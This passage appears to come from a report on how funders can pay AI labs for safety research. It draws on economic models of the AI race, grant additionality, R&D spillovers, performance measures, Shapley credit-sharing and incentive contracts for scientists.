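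Publishing safety findings leaves each lab free to get ahead on capability, so the prize still rewards speed. Gan notes that the effects differ but does not model shared safety findings. The closest experiment in the paper makes each month of safety research 25% more productive. If the labs kept the same speed, that would cut the risk from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing, and the risk falls only to 66%, so going faster cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

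Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about safety progress. They model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate in the background. The firms face no risk of disaster while they stay within what safety research can handle. If the risk beyond that point is high, profit alone leads them to hold back; if it is low, they race; and if it is intermediate, either can happen. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, because firms that stay within the safe limit can still grow quickly. The labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it, so they cannot punish a rival that speeds up.

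Restraint is harder to sustain when labs can hide new capabilities until release, because a lab that stops holding back can build a lead before the others respond. A funder who hopes that safety research will also slow the race should therefore find out how much labs can see of each other's progress.

### What the White House Accord changes

On September 29, 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

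Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because a lab gains as much from speeding up as before. It could still reduce risk by increasing safety work. If every lab raised the safety share of its computing from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would put the other 75% into capability research and leave none for customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

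One lab acting alone would reduce the risk less than a common rule would. If it slowed to the pace that rule would set, its rivals would cut capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%.

A funder can also read the accord as a list of work that the signatories have said they will pay for. A grant to one of them for an internal monitoring team would probably replace the company's own money. The promise is weak evidence of how much a company will spend, though, since even a token team would fulfill it.

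### More labs, more money, less safety

Gan fixes the amount of safety research, so the model cannot be used to predict how much labs would choose to do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models that choice. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which reduces the chance of disaster but slows the firm down. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

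When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build AGI even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it stayed out, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they use some of the extra resources for safety, but above the critical number it makes AGI more dangerous.

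This matters even to a funder who pays only for safety, because a lab can move its own money. Suppose a lab had planned to spend $30 million on a safety team and a foundation pays for the team instead. The lab can now spend its $30 million on anything, including a faster model.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, had already studied what labs do with cheaper resources. In their model, labs buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and the funder cannot control the division. Cheaper computing for everyone makes disaster less likely only if safety keeps up with performance. Suppose a lab doubles the computing it spends on each, and each doubling by itself would raise performance or safety by 41%. Safety then rises by 19% if each 1% gain in performance makes the system 0.5% less safe, but falls by 29% if each 1% gain makes it 2%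 less safe.

The cost of safety can be very low, or even negative, where customers refuse to buy unsafe products. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were capable and safe. In such cases the market rewards safety, and labs keep safety high even when they are closely matched.

Subsidizing a single lab works well if the subsidy is enormous, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner can be careful without falling behind. A moderate subsidy can do harm by making rivals neglect safety to keep up. The lab that worries most about disaster is not always the best one to subsidize, because its less worried rival may respond by taking more risks. The worried lab is less likely to respond that way if its rival gets the subsidy.

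Jensen and colleagues could not solve their model with algebra, so they computed the results for many combinations of parameter values and kept the claims that were true in all of them. These claims describe patterns in the computed results and have not been proven in general. The warning about moderate subsidies still deserves attention, since few funders could afford enormous ones.

### Would the lab have done it anyway?

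A grant for safety research may not add any research. In the two-lab example, a gift of $10 million leaves lab A at 8 units, because the ninth is still not worth its cost to the lab. A payment of $5 million per unit raises the total to 13. If the funder pays for all 13 units, it spends $65 million, including $40 million for research the lab would have done anyway. Paying only for units beyond the eighth gets the same result for $25 million, but the funder has to know that the lab would have done 8 on its own.

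The lab's customers may also cut back on their own safety work. Suppose each travel agency in Tsoy's model wants the equivalent of 100 units of training data, and the provider's work supplies 60, so the agency adds 40. If a funder pays the provider to supply 80, the agency adds only 20 and the chatbot is no safer. The subsidy improves safety only if the provider supplies more than 100. Tsoy therefore finds that a subsidy should go to the agencies while they are still training their own chatbots, and to the provider only once they have stopped.

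Subsidizing the agencies wastes some money too. Suppose the funder pays half their training costs, and doubling the data halves the cost of accidents. Each agency then wants 141 units instead of 100. But the provider cuts its contribution from 60 to 30, because the agencies will pay less for training they can now do cheaply themselves. The funder pays the equivalent of 56 units per agency to get 41 more.

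Nobody can observe what a lab would have done without a grant, but some evidence can indicate whether it would have done the work anyway. The clearest sign is a budget or hiring plan that included the project before the funder announced any money. Later documents are less reliable, because a lab that expects payment for going beyond its plan has a reason to shrink that plan. A public promise or a legal duty to do the work also suggests that the grant would replace the lab's own spending.

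A funder should also doubt that its money is needed if the project would soon pay for itself, for instance by reducing complaints from business customers, or if similar labs are doing the same work without outside funding. The case for paying is stronger if the lab has dropped the project, if rivals would get much of the benefit, or if the failure it addresses is too rare for customers to notice. The exploratory research that Trout suspects is undersupplied often fits this description.

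A lab's offer to cover most of the cost is harder to interpret. The project may have needed only a little outside funding, or the lab may have planned to do it anyway.

After the award, the funder should look at all the lab's safety work, not just the funded project. If the lab staffs the project with researchers from its other safety teams and does not replace them, the grant has mostly changed what they work on. Total safety spending is an unreliable measure because it may rise as the whole company grows, or stay flat because the grant prevented a cut. It is better to compare the winners with labs that applied and narrowly missed out. If most of those labs went ahead with their projects anyway, the winners probably would have done so without the grant.

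## Measuring what leaks and who produced it

The two-lab example used invented values for the spillover share and the rivalry loss. A funder dealing with real labs has to estimate both and then decide whose work produced the results it pays for. Economists have good methods for estimating spillovers across whole industries, but a funder has to adapt them before they are much use for a handful of AI labs.

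### Separating knowledge gained from sales lost

When one firm does more research, leaked knowledge raises another firm's value and rivalry lowers it, so a study that measures only the sum of the two effects can find no effect even when both are large.

Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen found a way to separate them in their 2013 paper, *Identifying Technology Spillovers*. Firms that use similar technology do not always sell similar products, so the method measures how close each pair of firms is in technology and, separately, in products. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) repeated the exercise in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, using data up to 2015 and 1,985 American firms instead of 705.

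Technological closeness compares how two firms spread their patents over 426 classes of technology. If a_k and b_k are the shares of their patents in class k, it equals

Σ a_k b_k / √(Σ a_k² × Σ b_k²)

Technological closeness is 0 for firms with no patent class in common and 1 for firms whose patents are spread across classes in the same proportions. For example, a firm with half its patents in speech recognition and half in chip design scores 0.71 against a firm that patents only in speech recognition. Product closeness is calculated the same way from the firms' sales in different industries.

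Each firm then gets two totals. One adds up every other firm's accumulated research spending, weighted by technological closeness, and represents what the firm could learn. The other weights the same spending by product closeness and represents the research that could reduce the firm's sales. The two totals are only moderately correlated (0.43), so their effects can be estimated separately.

Lucking and colleagues found that a firm's market value relative to its assets rises by about 3% when firms with similar technology increase their research by 10%, and falls by a little under 1% when its product rivals do the same. Research by firms with similar technology also raises the firm's productivity, while rivals' research has no detectable effect on it. This makes sense if rivals take a firm's customers without making it less efficient.

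A common shock, such as a technology boom, could produce some of this pattern by raising research and share prices together. Lucking and colleagues therefore used changes in tax credits, which make research cheaper for some firms for reasons unrelated to how promising their technology is. With this method, the estimated effect of neighbors' research on market value fell by two thirds. The rivalry effect barely changed, and the effect on productivity rose slightly.

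The returns to research follow from these estimates:

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6%

The median firm sells $2.345 of output a year for each dollar of accumulated research. A 1% increase in its own research raises its output by 0.015%, and a 1% increase in its neighbors' research raises it by 0.231%. Rivals' research lowers a firm's market value (an effect of 0.086). Lucking and colleagues assume that half of this loss comes from lower output and the rest from lower prices.

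An extra dollar of research therefore adds about 58 cents a year to the economy's output, of which other firms get 54. The firm that paid for the research earns 14 cents, 10 of which come from business it takes from rivals. The social return is about four times the private return.

The ratio is rough because the calculation treats all firms as alike and the estimated effects as causal. It is also not evidence that the problem is getting worse. In the sample used by the update, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, both returns are nearly flat from 1985 to 2015. The original 2013 estimates implied a ratio slightly below 3, and a draft of the update described the newer, higher ratio as an increase, but the newer sample has many more small firms.

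In the two-lab example, an extra unit of research is worth 18 to society and 8 to the lab, a ratio of 2.25. If the true ratio were 4, the best amount would be 32 units per lab instead of 18, and each lab would fall short by 24 units instead of 10. A ratio of 4 would still leave out most of the public-harm gap, because Lucking and colleagues measure what firms produce, not the harm that research prevents.

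### What firms do when rivals use their science

A lab deciding whether to fund a project cares about where its findings go. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) followed 800,000 papers by company scientists to the patents that cited them between 1980 and 2015. They count a citation in the firm's own patent as use of its own science and a citation in another firm's patent as a leak, which they weight more heavily when the two firms sell similar products.

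Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) found that firms produce more research when they use it themselves and less when their rivals use it. The figures here come from a draft of the paper and may differ a little from the final ones. The sample is 3,807 listed American manufacturers. Among firms with any cited papers, a firm's science received an average of 3.9 citations a year from its own patents and 8.6 from other firms' patents. Weighting the 8.6 by product closeness reduces it to 3.1, so much of the leakage went to firms that were not close competitors.

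A firm publishes about 5% fewer papers two years after citations by rivals double, and about 5% more after citations by its own patents double. Its market value also falls in the first case and rises in the second.

These estimates probably understate the harm from leakage. When a field becomes promising, a firm does more research in it and its rivals cite that research more, which makes leakage look harmless. To correct for this, the draft uses state and federal tax credits to predict how much each rival will patent, and then uses only the predicted part of the rivals' activity. With this correction, a doubling of rival citations is associated with about 10% fewer papers. For an average firm, one extra citation by a close rival reduces its output by about a fifth of a paper, and roughly 0.6 of a citation by the firm's own patents offsets that loss.

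The tax-credit estimate could partly reflect competition rather than leaks. A tax credit that makes a rival's research cheaper also makes the rival a stronger competitor, which could lead a firm to cut its own research. The draft controls for rivals' total research only in the estimates that don't use tax credits, where the effect on papers stays at about 5 to 6%. The draft doesn't claim to have shown cause and effect. The direction of the result is believable, but a funder shouldn't put much trust in its exact size.

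Firms in Lucking and colleagues' data spend slightly more on research when their rivals do. A 10% increase in rivals' research goes with an increase of about 0.5% in a firm's research spending relative to sales. (The paper's text says 5.4%, but its coefficient implies a tenth of that.) This is compatible with the previous result, because a firm may spend more in total to keep up with its rivals and still cut the scientific work that helps them most.

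Arora and colleagues provide evidence that the rivalry loss d in the two-lab example is usually positive. A safety funder should start from that assumption and ask for specific evidence before accepting a lab's claim that it gains when its rivals become safer.

### What carries over to AI safety

Bloom and colleagues' method requires firms that share technology but not customers. The leading AI labs share both, and there are so few of them that no statistical technique could tell apart the effects of learning from each other and of taking each other's customers. A funder could include firms outside the group, such as a medical software maker that uses a lab's safety tools but doesn't sell chatbots, because nearly all of what that firm gains is spillover.

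Patents are also a poor record of safety findings, which labs often release as blog posts, technical reports and code. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, calls this the "blogification" of research in an article excerpted by the blog Roughly Daily. He points out that a recent analysis of AI companies' papers did not count such releases. The analysis found that Chinese firms consistently published more papers than American ones, which may partly reflect where firms in each country release their findings.

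Treating everything a lab publishes as leaked would also be a mistake. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) studies how established firms respond to university research, using changes in federal research budgets that depended on which politicians sat on the relevant committees. Firms responded to university inventions and new PhDs, but hardly at all to abstract knowledge. The inventions reduced firms' demand for in-house research. This weakens the earlier suggestion that funding university safety research would lead labs to do more of their own, unless the money trains people whom the labs then hire.

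Recent data show that labs have become more secretive about how they build their models. The news site Semafor traced the change to the commercial race that followed the release of ChatGPT, when leading AI firms began asking employees to keep results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, finds that developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold their training code, the size of their datasets and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). The total number of AI publications still kept growing.

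*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. About one in eight dealt with safety or reliability. The companies' research shifted toward alignment and testing before release, and away from problems after release, such as bias. There were large gaps in research on AI in healthcare and finance, and on persuasive and addictive features. Some of this missing work may exist inside the companies, since they hold the data on how people use their products, but a count of papers cannot distinguish unpublished research from research that was never done.

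A funder can roughly estimate a lab's spillover share by asking engineers how much work its findings would save a rival. If a rival would need ten months to develop a detector from scratch but four months with the published method, the spillover share for that finding is 0.6. If the lab spends $20 million on projects like this and $10 million on projects it keeps secret, its overall β is 0.4. Engineers who work for neither lab should make the estimate, because a rival that expects to pay for what it uses has a reason to understate how much the finding helps. If they can only place β between 0.3 and 0.5, the estimate of missing research in the two-lab example is uncertain by about 3 units per lab.

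### Five ways to credit a result

To pay for research, a funder also needs a contractible measure and someone to credit. Each of the usual candidates misses something important:

| Measure | What it misses | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Findings released in other forms, and whether the work was any good | Split one finding into several papers |
| Citations | Use that nobody writes down | Cite yourself, or trade citations with friends |
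| Released code | Ideas that need no code, and whether anyone runs it | Inflate downloads, or leave out a part that users need |
| Adoption in a rival's published safety documents | Use that the rival keeps quiet about | Agree to mention each other's tools |
| Replicated evaluations | Theory and other work with no score to repeat | Choose easy tests and friendly replicators |

Papers are the easiest output to count, but their number is a poor measure of effort, especially now that AI can draft them. A funder can use papers to check that a lab has disclosed what it promised, without paying for each one.

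Citations are better evidence if the funder counts only some of them. In the draft by Arora and colleagues, a firm did more research after its own patents cited its science only if the papers were less than about five years old, and only if the patents were influential. In-house patent attorneys might cite the firm's own papers more often because they know them best, but allowing for this did not change the results. A newer problem for safety papers is that language models invent references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to measure this. An invented reference with real authors' names could give the wrong people credit if a computer matches citations loosely.

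Released code can prove that a method works, since anyone can run it. Ghosh argues that what matters is whether companies release enough code, data or model weights for others to verify their work and build on it. A funder could pay only after an outside team has used the release to reproduce the main result on its own computers. Download counts are much weaker evidence, because a program can download the same file many times.

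Labs usually publish a safety report with each major model, and a rival's report that names a tool is good evidence that the tool was useful. But the rival decides what goes in the report, and it may rewrite the tool under another name or leave it out to avoid helping a competitor earn money. A later section covers how to pay for adoption.

A replicated evaluation is one that a separate team has repeated with the same result. This matters because, as Stanford HAI notes, independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. Replication shows that a result is reliable, but a reliable test can still measure nothing important. Replication also costs money, and the funder should choose who does it.

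### Which measures deserve weight

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) gives a rule for choosing among the five measures, called the informativeness principle. Pay should depend on a measure if, and only if, it adds information about effort to what the others already provide. This rule is better than using all five measures or only the one closest to what the funder wants.

The rule comes from the best contract for a worker who dislikes risk. Suppose the payer sees two results, x and y, and wants effort level a. Pay s must satisfy

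1/u′(s) = λ + μ × f_a(x, y | a) / f(x, y | a)

Here u′(s) is the value to the worker of one more dollar, and λ and μ are positive constants. The function f gives the probability of seeing x and y when effort is a, and f_a is how much that probability rises with a little more effort. The worker should therefore earn more when the results are ones that hard work makes more likely. If y does not change the last fraction once x is known, y should not affect pay, since tying pay to y would only add risk.

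For example, suppose a lab's score on a replicated evaluation equals its effort plus luck with a variance of 1, and its citation score equals effort plus separate luck with a variance of 4. The best estimate of effort puts 80% of the weight on the evaluation and 20% on citations. Its variance is 0.8, compared with 1 for the evaluation alone. Now suppose the funder also counts news stories, which journalists write only in response to the evaluation. The number of stories adds no information about effort, so it should get no weight even if the funder values publicity.

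A measure can be useful even if the lab's effort does not affect it, which is why relative performance pay can use a rival's result to adjust for shocks that affect both labs.

The principle assumes that measures cost nothing to collect and that nobody can fake them. It also assumes that the worker has only one task, and this assumption causes the most trouble in research.

### Effort drifts toward the measured task

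In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered workers with several tasks, only some of which the payer can measure. Paying more for a measured task draws effort away from the others if the tasks compete for the worker's time and attention. This can do enough harm that a fixed salary works better than a bonus.

A hypothetical researcher divides her effort between improving a detector's test score (t₁) and making the detector usable by other labs (t₂). Nobody can measure the second task well. She enjoys both tasks and gains 6 from each unit of effort on either, but the strain of the work subtracts t₁²/2 + t₂²/2 + t₁t₂/2 from her total gain. The last term means that work on one task makes the other more tiring. With a fixed salary, she does 4 units of each. If the lab adds a bonus of 3 for each unit of t₁, she does 8 units of t₁ and only 2 of t₂.

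The bonus has raised the measured test score by four units and lowered usability by two. If the funder values a unit of usability more than twice as much as a unit of test score, the bonus has made the research less valuable at extra expense to the lab.

A lab can reduce this problem by giving the two tasks to different people. Holmström and Milgrom recommend grouping tasks by how easy they are to measure, so that strong bonuses for some workers do not distort the work of others. A lab might pay bonuses to a team that runs standard tests and fixed salaries to researchers who work on open-ended questions. The funder can do the same with separate grants. Otherwise it needs at least a crude measure of the neglected task, such as whether an outside engineer can get the detector running in a day.

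Strauss and colleagues found that companies concentrate on alignment and testing before release. This theory would predict that pattern if those topics are easier to score, but the pattern is not evidence that pay caused it. Companies may find these topics more useful, or prefer not to publish on problems with products they already sell.

### Splitting credit between contributors

Even a perfect measure of a joint result doesn't show who earned it. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint gain. His method supposes that contributors join the project one at a time and credits each with the value they add on joining. Because that value depends on the order in which they join, the method averages it over all possible orders.

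Suppose a funder will pay $12 million for a deception detector that lab A, lab B and a university team U built together. A had the main idea, B supplied a way of training the detector, and U assembled a large set of test transcripts. Judges estimate what each group could have produced without the others, in millions of dollars:

| Contributors | A | B | U | A and B | A and U | B and U | All three |
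|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 12 |

If the joining order is A, B, U, then A adds $4 million, B adds $5 million and U adds $3 million. If the order is B, U, A, then B adds $2 million, U adds nothing and A adds $10 million. The averages over all six orders are $7 million for A, $3.5 million for B and $1.5 million for U.

These shares always add up to the total, unlike payments under simpler rules. Paying each contributor the value the project would lose without them would cost 10 + 5 + 3 = $18 million, more than the detector is worth. Paying each contributor for what they could have done alone would distribute only $6 million and give U nothing, even though U's transcripts add $3 million to the detector's value.

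The table of values is the weak point, because only the last number describes something that happened and the judges must guess the other six. With ten contributors, they would have to value 1,023 groups. Contributors can also gain by splitting into more than one company. If A and B are both essential to a $12 million result, each gets $6 million. If A splits into two companies and both are essential, the three companies get $4 million each, and A's owners collect $8 million. A funder should set the list of contributors before the work begins and treat companies with the same owner as one.

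A fair division of credit may also be a weak incentive. If extra work by A would add $3 million to the value of the full project but nothing to what any smaller group could produce, the Shapley rule gives A only $1 million of that gain. The rule works better for settling a dispute over a prize than for motivating close collaboration.

### Paying for luck

A useless method can also pass a sound test by chance, and the usual standard in statistics allows this about 2.5% of the time. Suppose that one in 20 ideas for a detector works, and that working detectors pass the test 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 ideas, 40 working detectors and about 24 useless ones will pass. If the funder pays for every pass, more than a third of its payments will go to useless detectors.

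A lab may also test ideas that it knows are bad. If a test costs the lab $20,000 and a pass earns $1 million, a worthless idea with a 2.5% chance of passing earns $25,000 on average, so it is worth testing. To prevent this, the bonus must be less than the lab's cost divided by the chance of a false pass, which is $800,000 here. If automation cuts the cost of a test to $1,000, the limit falls to $40,000. If the funder pays only after a second, independent test confirms the result, the chance of a false pass falls to one in 1,600, and the limit rises to $1.6 million even with $1,000 tests. The share of payments that go to false passes also falls, from 37% to about 2%. The funder must still require labs to register their tests in advance, because a lab that quietly tries 20 useless detectors has a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

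*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out what a contract should reward in this situation. They consider an engineer at an online company who knows more than the company does about how good a new feature is. The engineer decides whether to run a costly, noisy experiment, and the company launches the feature if it passes. The contract can include a fixed bonus for a launch and a share of the feature's long-run value. Liu and colleagues judge a contract by the fraction of the best possible profit that it guarantees the company, whatever the engineer knows.

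Paying the engineer a share of long-run value seems the natural way to deal with false positives, because luck in the test does not last. An engineer who bears 15% of the cost of testing and gets 15% of the value gains exactly when the experiment is worth running, but only if that share includes losses. Large losses could exceed what the engineer is able to pay.

The same problem would arise with a safety lab. Suppose a test costs the lab $0.3 million and the funder $1.7 million, and the lab gets 15% of the long-run value. A detector is sure to pass the test, but is equally likely to prevent $10 million of harm or to cause $12 million of harm by giving its users false confidence. On average the project loses $3 million, including the cost of the test. If the lab had to pay its full share of the harm, $1.8 million, it would expect to lose money, so it would drop the project. If it can pay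 only $0.4 million, it expects to gain $0.25 million and goes ahead.

Liu and colleagues find that the best contract depends on the effect of ordinary ideas. If ordinary ideas do nothing, which they consider realistic in many settings, a fixed bonus alone is best. Good ideas pass more often than bad ones, so the bonus rewards quality without paying extra for the most valuable features. If ordinary ideas are good enough to be worth testing on their own, engineers may also test harmful ones, so the engineer must bear part of the losses. When the limit on what the engineer can pay is very low, no contract of this type guarantees the company anything. When the limit is somewhat higher, only a contract that combines a bonus with a share of the value can provide a guarantee.

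If the company knows very little about the range of possible outcomes, a bonus alone discourages ideas that rarely succeed but are extremely valuable when they do, because such ideas may pass less often than useless ones. If the company also cares mainly about projects with a high expected value, the best contract combines a bonus with a value share.

Exploratory safety research looks most like this last case, while routine improvements to a known test look more like the case where a bonus is enough. A funder could therefore pay a fixed sum for a replicated improvement to an existing detector. For exploratory work, it could pay a smaller sum for the first replicated result and withhold the rest until the method has worked in later tests on new models. The delay also helps with limited liability, because the funder can withhold money that the lab could not have repaid. But later tests only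 approximate long-run value. If a method is meant to prevent a failure that happens once in fifty years, the payment will come due long before anyone knows whether the method worked.

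## How a lab's own pay rules respond to leakage

A lab with a positive rivalry loss has a reason to give the smallest rewards to the research that leaks most, whatever a funder has promised the lab. The size of the reduction depends on how strong the competition is and how much of the research leaks.

### Two labs and their scientists

Lacetera and Zirulia model two competing firms that each employ one scientist, who stands here for a lab's whole research staff. She does proprietary research (P), which stays inside the lab, and open research (O), part of which leaks to the rival. Both lower the cost of the lab's product. Making one unit costs lab A

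c_A = c − P_A − O_A − βO_B

Here β is the spillover share of open research only. Lab A can charge a price of M − q_A − δq_B, where q_A and q_B are the amounts the two labs sell. The number δ measures competition, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones.

The lab cannot observe the scientist's effort, and it cannot tie her pay to its costs or profits because no outsider could verify them. It can count patents and papers, which reflect her proprietary effort P and open effort O respectively, plus some luck. It therefore pays her a fixed salary, plus bonuses of s_P and s_O per unit of measured proprietary and open research. She also gains θ from each unit of open research, because she enjoys it and it earns her a reputation among other scientists. Her disutility from effort is γ(P² + O²)/2.

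Events happen in this order:

1. Both labs offer their scientists a contract at the same time.
2. The scientists choose how much of each kind of research to do.
3. The labs pay them according to the patents and papers.
4. The labs decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

We solve the model from the last step backward. Each dollar off A's unit cost raises A's sales by 2/(4 − δ²), and each dollar off B's unit cost lowers A's sales by δ/(4 − δ²). The scientist does s_P/γ units of proprietary research and (s_O + θ)/γ units of open research. Knowing all this, each lab sets bonuses of

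s_P = 4[γ(M − c) + (1 + β)θ] / [γk − 4 − 2(1 + β)(2 − βδ)]

s_O = s_P × (1 − βδ/2)

where k = (2 + δ)²(2 − δ). The second formula shows the penalty for leakiness. A share β of each unit of open research reaches the rival, and what reaches the rival costs the lab δ/2 times as much as the same knowledge is worth to the lab itself.

In the two-lab example, that ratio is d/a = 0.4, so δ is 0.8. If we set M − c = 12.52, γ = 2 and θ = 0, the bonuses for the whole staff are $10 million per unit of proprietary research and $8 million per unit of open research. These match the values that a lab in that example put on a unit that stayed inside (a) and a unit that half leaked (a − βd).

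### When leakage lowers bonuses

Keeping those numbers and changing only competition and leakage gives these bonuses, with proprietary research first and open research second:

| Competition | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (δ = 0.2) | 10.6 and 10.6 | 13.0 and 12.3 | 16.1 and 14.5 |
| As in the two-lab example (δ = 0.8) | 9.3 and 9.3 | 10.0 and 8.0 | 10.0 and 6.0 |
| Identical products (δ = 1) | 10.0 and 10.0 | 10.5 and 7.9 | 10.0 and 5.0 |

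When competition is weak, leakage raises both bonuses. The other lab's findings lower each lab's costs, so it sells more, and a further cost cut is worth more because it applies to more sales. The rival's costs fall too, but that does little harm when the two labs have mostly different customers.

When competition is strong, a lab that pays for open research helps a rival take its customers, so the open bonus falls. With identical products and high leakage, the proprietary bonus falls as well, even though proprietary research doesn't leak. The labs do so little open research that their costs rise and their sales shrink, which makes every kind of cost cut less valuable. In the example, the proprietary bonus falls by only 5% as β goes from 0.5 to 1, while the open bonus falls by more than a third.

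The dividing line in Lacetera and Zirulia's appendix is δ = 2/(1 + 2β). Below the line, more leakage raises the proprietary bonus, and above it, more leakage lowers the open bonus. If scientists have no taste for open work, the proprietary bonus also falls above the line. With identical products, a lab crosses the line when β reaches 0.5. If δ is below two thirds, it never does. The open bonus can also fall below the line, as it does in the middle row of the table. (One of the paper's corollaries says that the open bonus always falls with leakage if δ is above two thirds or β is above one half. That is too broad, as the last two entries in the top row show.)

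The fall in proprietary bonuses is also the least robust of these results. An earlier version of the model, in Lacetera and Zirulia's *Knowledge Spillovers, Competition, and R&D Incentive Contracts* (2008), includes a numerical example with risk-averse scientists. In that example, leakage raises the proprietary bonus at every level of competition and lowers the open bonus when competition is strong. A funder should therefore worry mainly about the open bonus.

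In the earlier version, a lab also offers weaker bonuses for whatever it measures less precisely, because researchers want extra pay for bearing the risk. If patents were a precise sign of effort, but papers were noisy enough to halve the open bonus, that bonus would drop from 80% of the proprietary bonus to 40% in the two-lab example. If a funder pays for independent replication, the lab gets a better measure of open work and may reward it more, at no further cost to the funder.

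Lacetera and Zirulia suggest stronger intellectual property protection for highly competitive industries. In the bottom row of the table, cutting β from 1 to 0 doubles the open bonus and, with it, open research. But each lab spends more to end up with the same amount of open knowledge as before.

### Researchers who like open work

A lab that hires people who would do open research anyway may raise its bonuses rather than cut them. Suppose the scientist in the two-lab example gets enjoyment worth 5 from each unit of open research. Her lab then raises the open bonus from 8 to 10.4 and the proprietary bonus from 10 to 13. It does so because she does more open research, which lowers the lab's costs and increases its sales, making both kinds of research more valuable to it.

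Her fixed salary falls by about 60 because the job is now more attractive, but her expected bonuses rise by about 82, so her total pay rises. If her taste for open work were much stronger, her total pay could rise or fall.

This may explain why the economist Scott Stern found in 2004 that firms which let scientists publish offered them lower wages. His finding suggests that scientists accept less money in exchange for being allowed to publish. Lacetera and Zirulia point out that Stern observed fixed salaries, which their model also predicts will fall. They cite a study of a large biotechnology company in which performance pay rose with a scientist's publications, most clearly for those with PhDs.

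Neither study tested how leakage affects bonuses, but there is some evidence on competition. The pound's sharp rise in 1996 exposed some British industries to more new competition than others. Cuñat and Guadalupe (2005), in *How Does Product Market Competition Shape Incentive Contracts?*, found that this competition led firms to tie pay more closely to performance, particularly for executives. In Lacetera and Zirulia's model, more competition has this effect only when competition is already strong and little knowledge leaks. The results on leakage are so far mainly theoretical, and they assume that a bonus doesn't reduce a researcher's enjoyment of the work.

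### The right to publish as part of pay

In Lacetera and Zirulia's model, findings leak through conversations and job changes, and a lab can publish a paper without leaking anything. Often, though, findings leak through the paper itself. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) models a firm and a scientist who bargain over her wage and how much she may publish. Publishing earns her credit with other scientists but makes competitors more likely to catch up with the firm.

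Suppose a project is worth $10 million to a lab if the findings stay secret, and the lab and its researcher have equal bargaining power. They split the value equally, so her wage is $5 million. If publishing would be worth $3 million to her and cost the lab $2 million, they agree to publish and her wage falls to $2.5 million. Each is half a million dollars better off than if the findings had stayed secret.

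A lab that would lose $4 million by publishing its findings keeps them secret. A funder can get it to publish for slightly more than $1 million, because the lab recovers the other $3 million by paying the researcher less. This works only if the lab can still negotiate her pay. If her salary is already fixed, the lab would bear the whole $4 million loss and ask the funder to cover all of it.

The right to publish is also worth less to a scientist when fewer others publish. Part of its value comes from being cited by others who build on her work, and they can cite her only if they publish too. Suppose half of the $3 million comes from such citations. If other labs stop publishing, the right is worth only $1.5 million, which no longer covers even a $2 million loss to the lab. Gans and colleagues find that a field can therefore settle into either openness or secrecy under the same conditions.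 A funder that persuades several labs to publish at once may achieve more than one that persuades them separately.

Patents can make publishing safer for a firm by keeping imitators out, but publishing can reduce what the firm later earns from licensing the patent. Gans and colleagues describe one case that fits each effect. Human Genome Sciences, a biotechnology company, published 52 research articles in 1999 but fewer than 40 a year from 2001 to 2004, after the US tightened its rules on gene patents. IBM's inventors published less in the 1990s, after the company began to push for patents and license fees in 1989. These two cases are weak evidence, because companies publish less for many reasons. A lab that releases safety findings as unpatented code has no patent to keep imitators out, so it probably loses more by publishing than a firm with patents does.

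A lab may also let researchers publish in order to get results sooner. Gans and colleagues assume that the lab cannot write a contract on how fast a researcher works. But a researcher who will get credit for a finding wants it early, and may work faster to get it. The lab can find the faster results worth the leaked knowledge, especially if it is racing a rival for a patent.

### Why labs may prefer not to see effort

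Measuring research better doesn't always raise a lab's profits. Chalioti (2015), in *Incentive contracts under product market competition and R&D spillovers*, argues that firms in highly competitive industries do so much research to win each other's customers that it uses up their profits. Firms that cannot see their researchers' effort have to pay them extra to accept risky bonuses, so they offer weaker bonuses. Competing firms then do less research, and both can earn higher profits.

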